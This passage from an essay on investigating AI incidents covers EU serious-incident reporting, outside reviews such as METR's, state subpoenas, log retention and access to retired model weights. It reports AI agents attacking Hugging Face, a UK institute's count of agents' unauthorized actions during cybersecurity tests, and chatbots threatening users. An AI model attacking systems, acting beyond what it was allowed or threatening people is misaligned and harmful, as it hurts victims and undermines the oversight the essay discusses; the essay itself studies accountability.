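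A&O Shearman describes draft EU guidance from September 2025 on reporting serious incidents under the AI Act. The guidance is for companies that provide or use "high-risk" systems, which include software for screening job applicants but not most general chatbots. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the EU has since postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems to December 2027, and for those covered by existing product rules to August 2028.

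The same amendments put the EU's AI Office in charge of products whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and it will receive the serious-incident reports for those products. One regulator could then compare incidents at several companies, which would help with the fourth claim. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents. Under the third draft of their code of practice, quoted by Ezell and colleagues, these reports would include the chain of events, a root-cause analysis and a description of the outputs that led to the incident. That is much closer to what an investigator needs than California's four items, but a chatbot merely threatening or insulting someone would probably not count as a serious incident.

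### Outside investigators

An outside investigator is most useful if the company can't choose the questions. METR (2026) took no payment for its review of the Hugging Face attack, which removes one reason to doubt it. But the review's scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes, and Mission Local reported that the researchers had agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. The findings about the agents can still be sound, though they can't support conclusions about the company's conduct.

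METR has called for a root-cause investigation. According to The Decoder, the investigators would try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and judge whether the developer's fixes addressed the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and suggests narrower reviews could establish the basic facts sooner.

Public bodies can also run their own tests, which gives them access to the logs. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 17 unauthorized actions by agents during its cybersecurity tests, 15 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. IST considered the institute's report the most comprehensive of the disclosures it examined that summer. To conclude from these counts that Claude behaves worse, one would also need to know how many runs each model had and whether a few runs produced most of the actions.

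Prosecutors can demand records that a company would not volunteer. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) reported in October 2026 that California's attorney general had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. The state sued the following month, arguing that poor security had made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The case may produce useful documents. But the state can try to prove poor security without finding out what in the training made the agents attack, so its lawyers may have little reason to pursue that question.

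### Privacy, secrecy and retired models

The rail company's log contains the passenger's messages and perhaps his address. Ezell and colleagues would put a redacted version in the report and let investigators see the original. Redaction can interfere with a replay, though, because a deleted detail may have triggered the threat. The investigator could substitute an invented address and check whether the rate stays at about 8%.

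Privacy rules also limit how long companies keep conversations. At the time of the paper, Anthropic kept them for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers arrange for no storage. Under a 30-day limit, the log of the Indian user's quarrel with Sydney in November 2022 would have been deleted before the new Bing launched. Before the records expire, therefore, someone has to order the company to keep them. A group of state attorneys general told OpenAI to do this after the Hugging Face attack.

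Companies have legitimate reasons to keep their system prompts and training methods from competitors. An investigator could agree to keep them confidential and publish only the design of the replays and the counts. Readers would have to trust her about the confidential details, but they could still check whether the counts supported her conclusion.

A retired model is harder to investigate, because even a perfect log is of limited use if nobody can run the checkpoint that produced the reply. A company could avoid this by storing the old weights with the software and settings needed to run them, and giving investigators access on request. Anyone can keep a copy of an open model, so researchers will be able to repeat the experiments on Gemma's distress years from now. Only Microsoft and OpenAI could run similar experiments on Sydney, and only if they kept the checkpoint.
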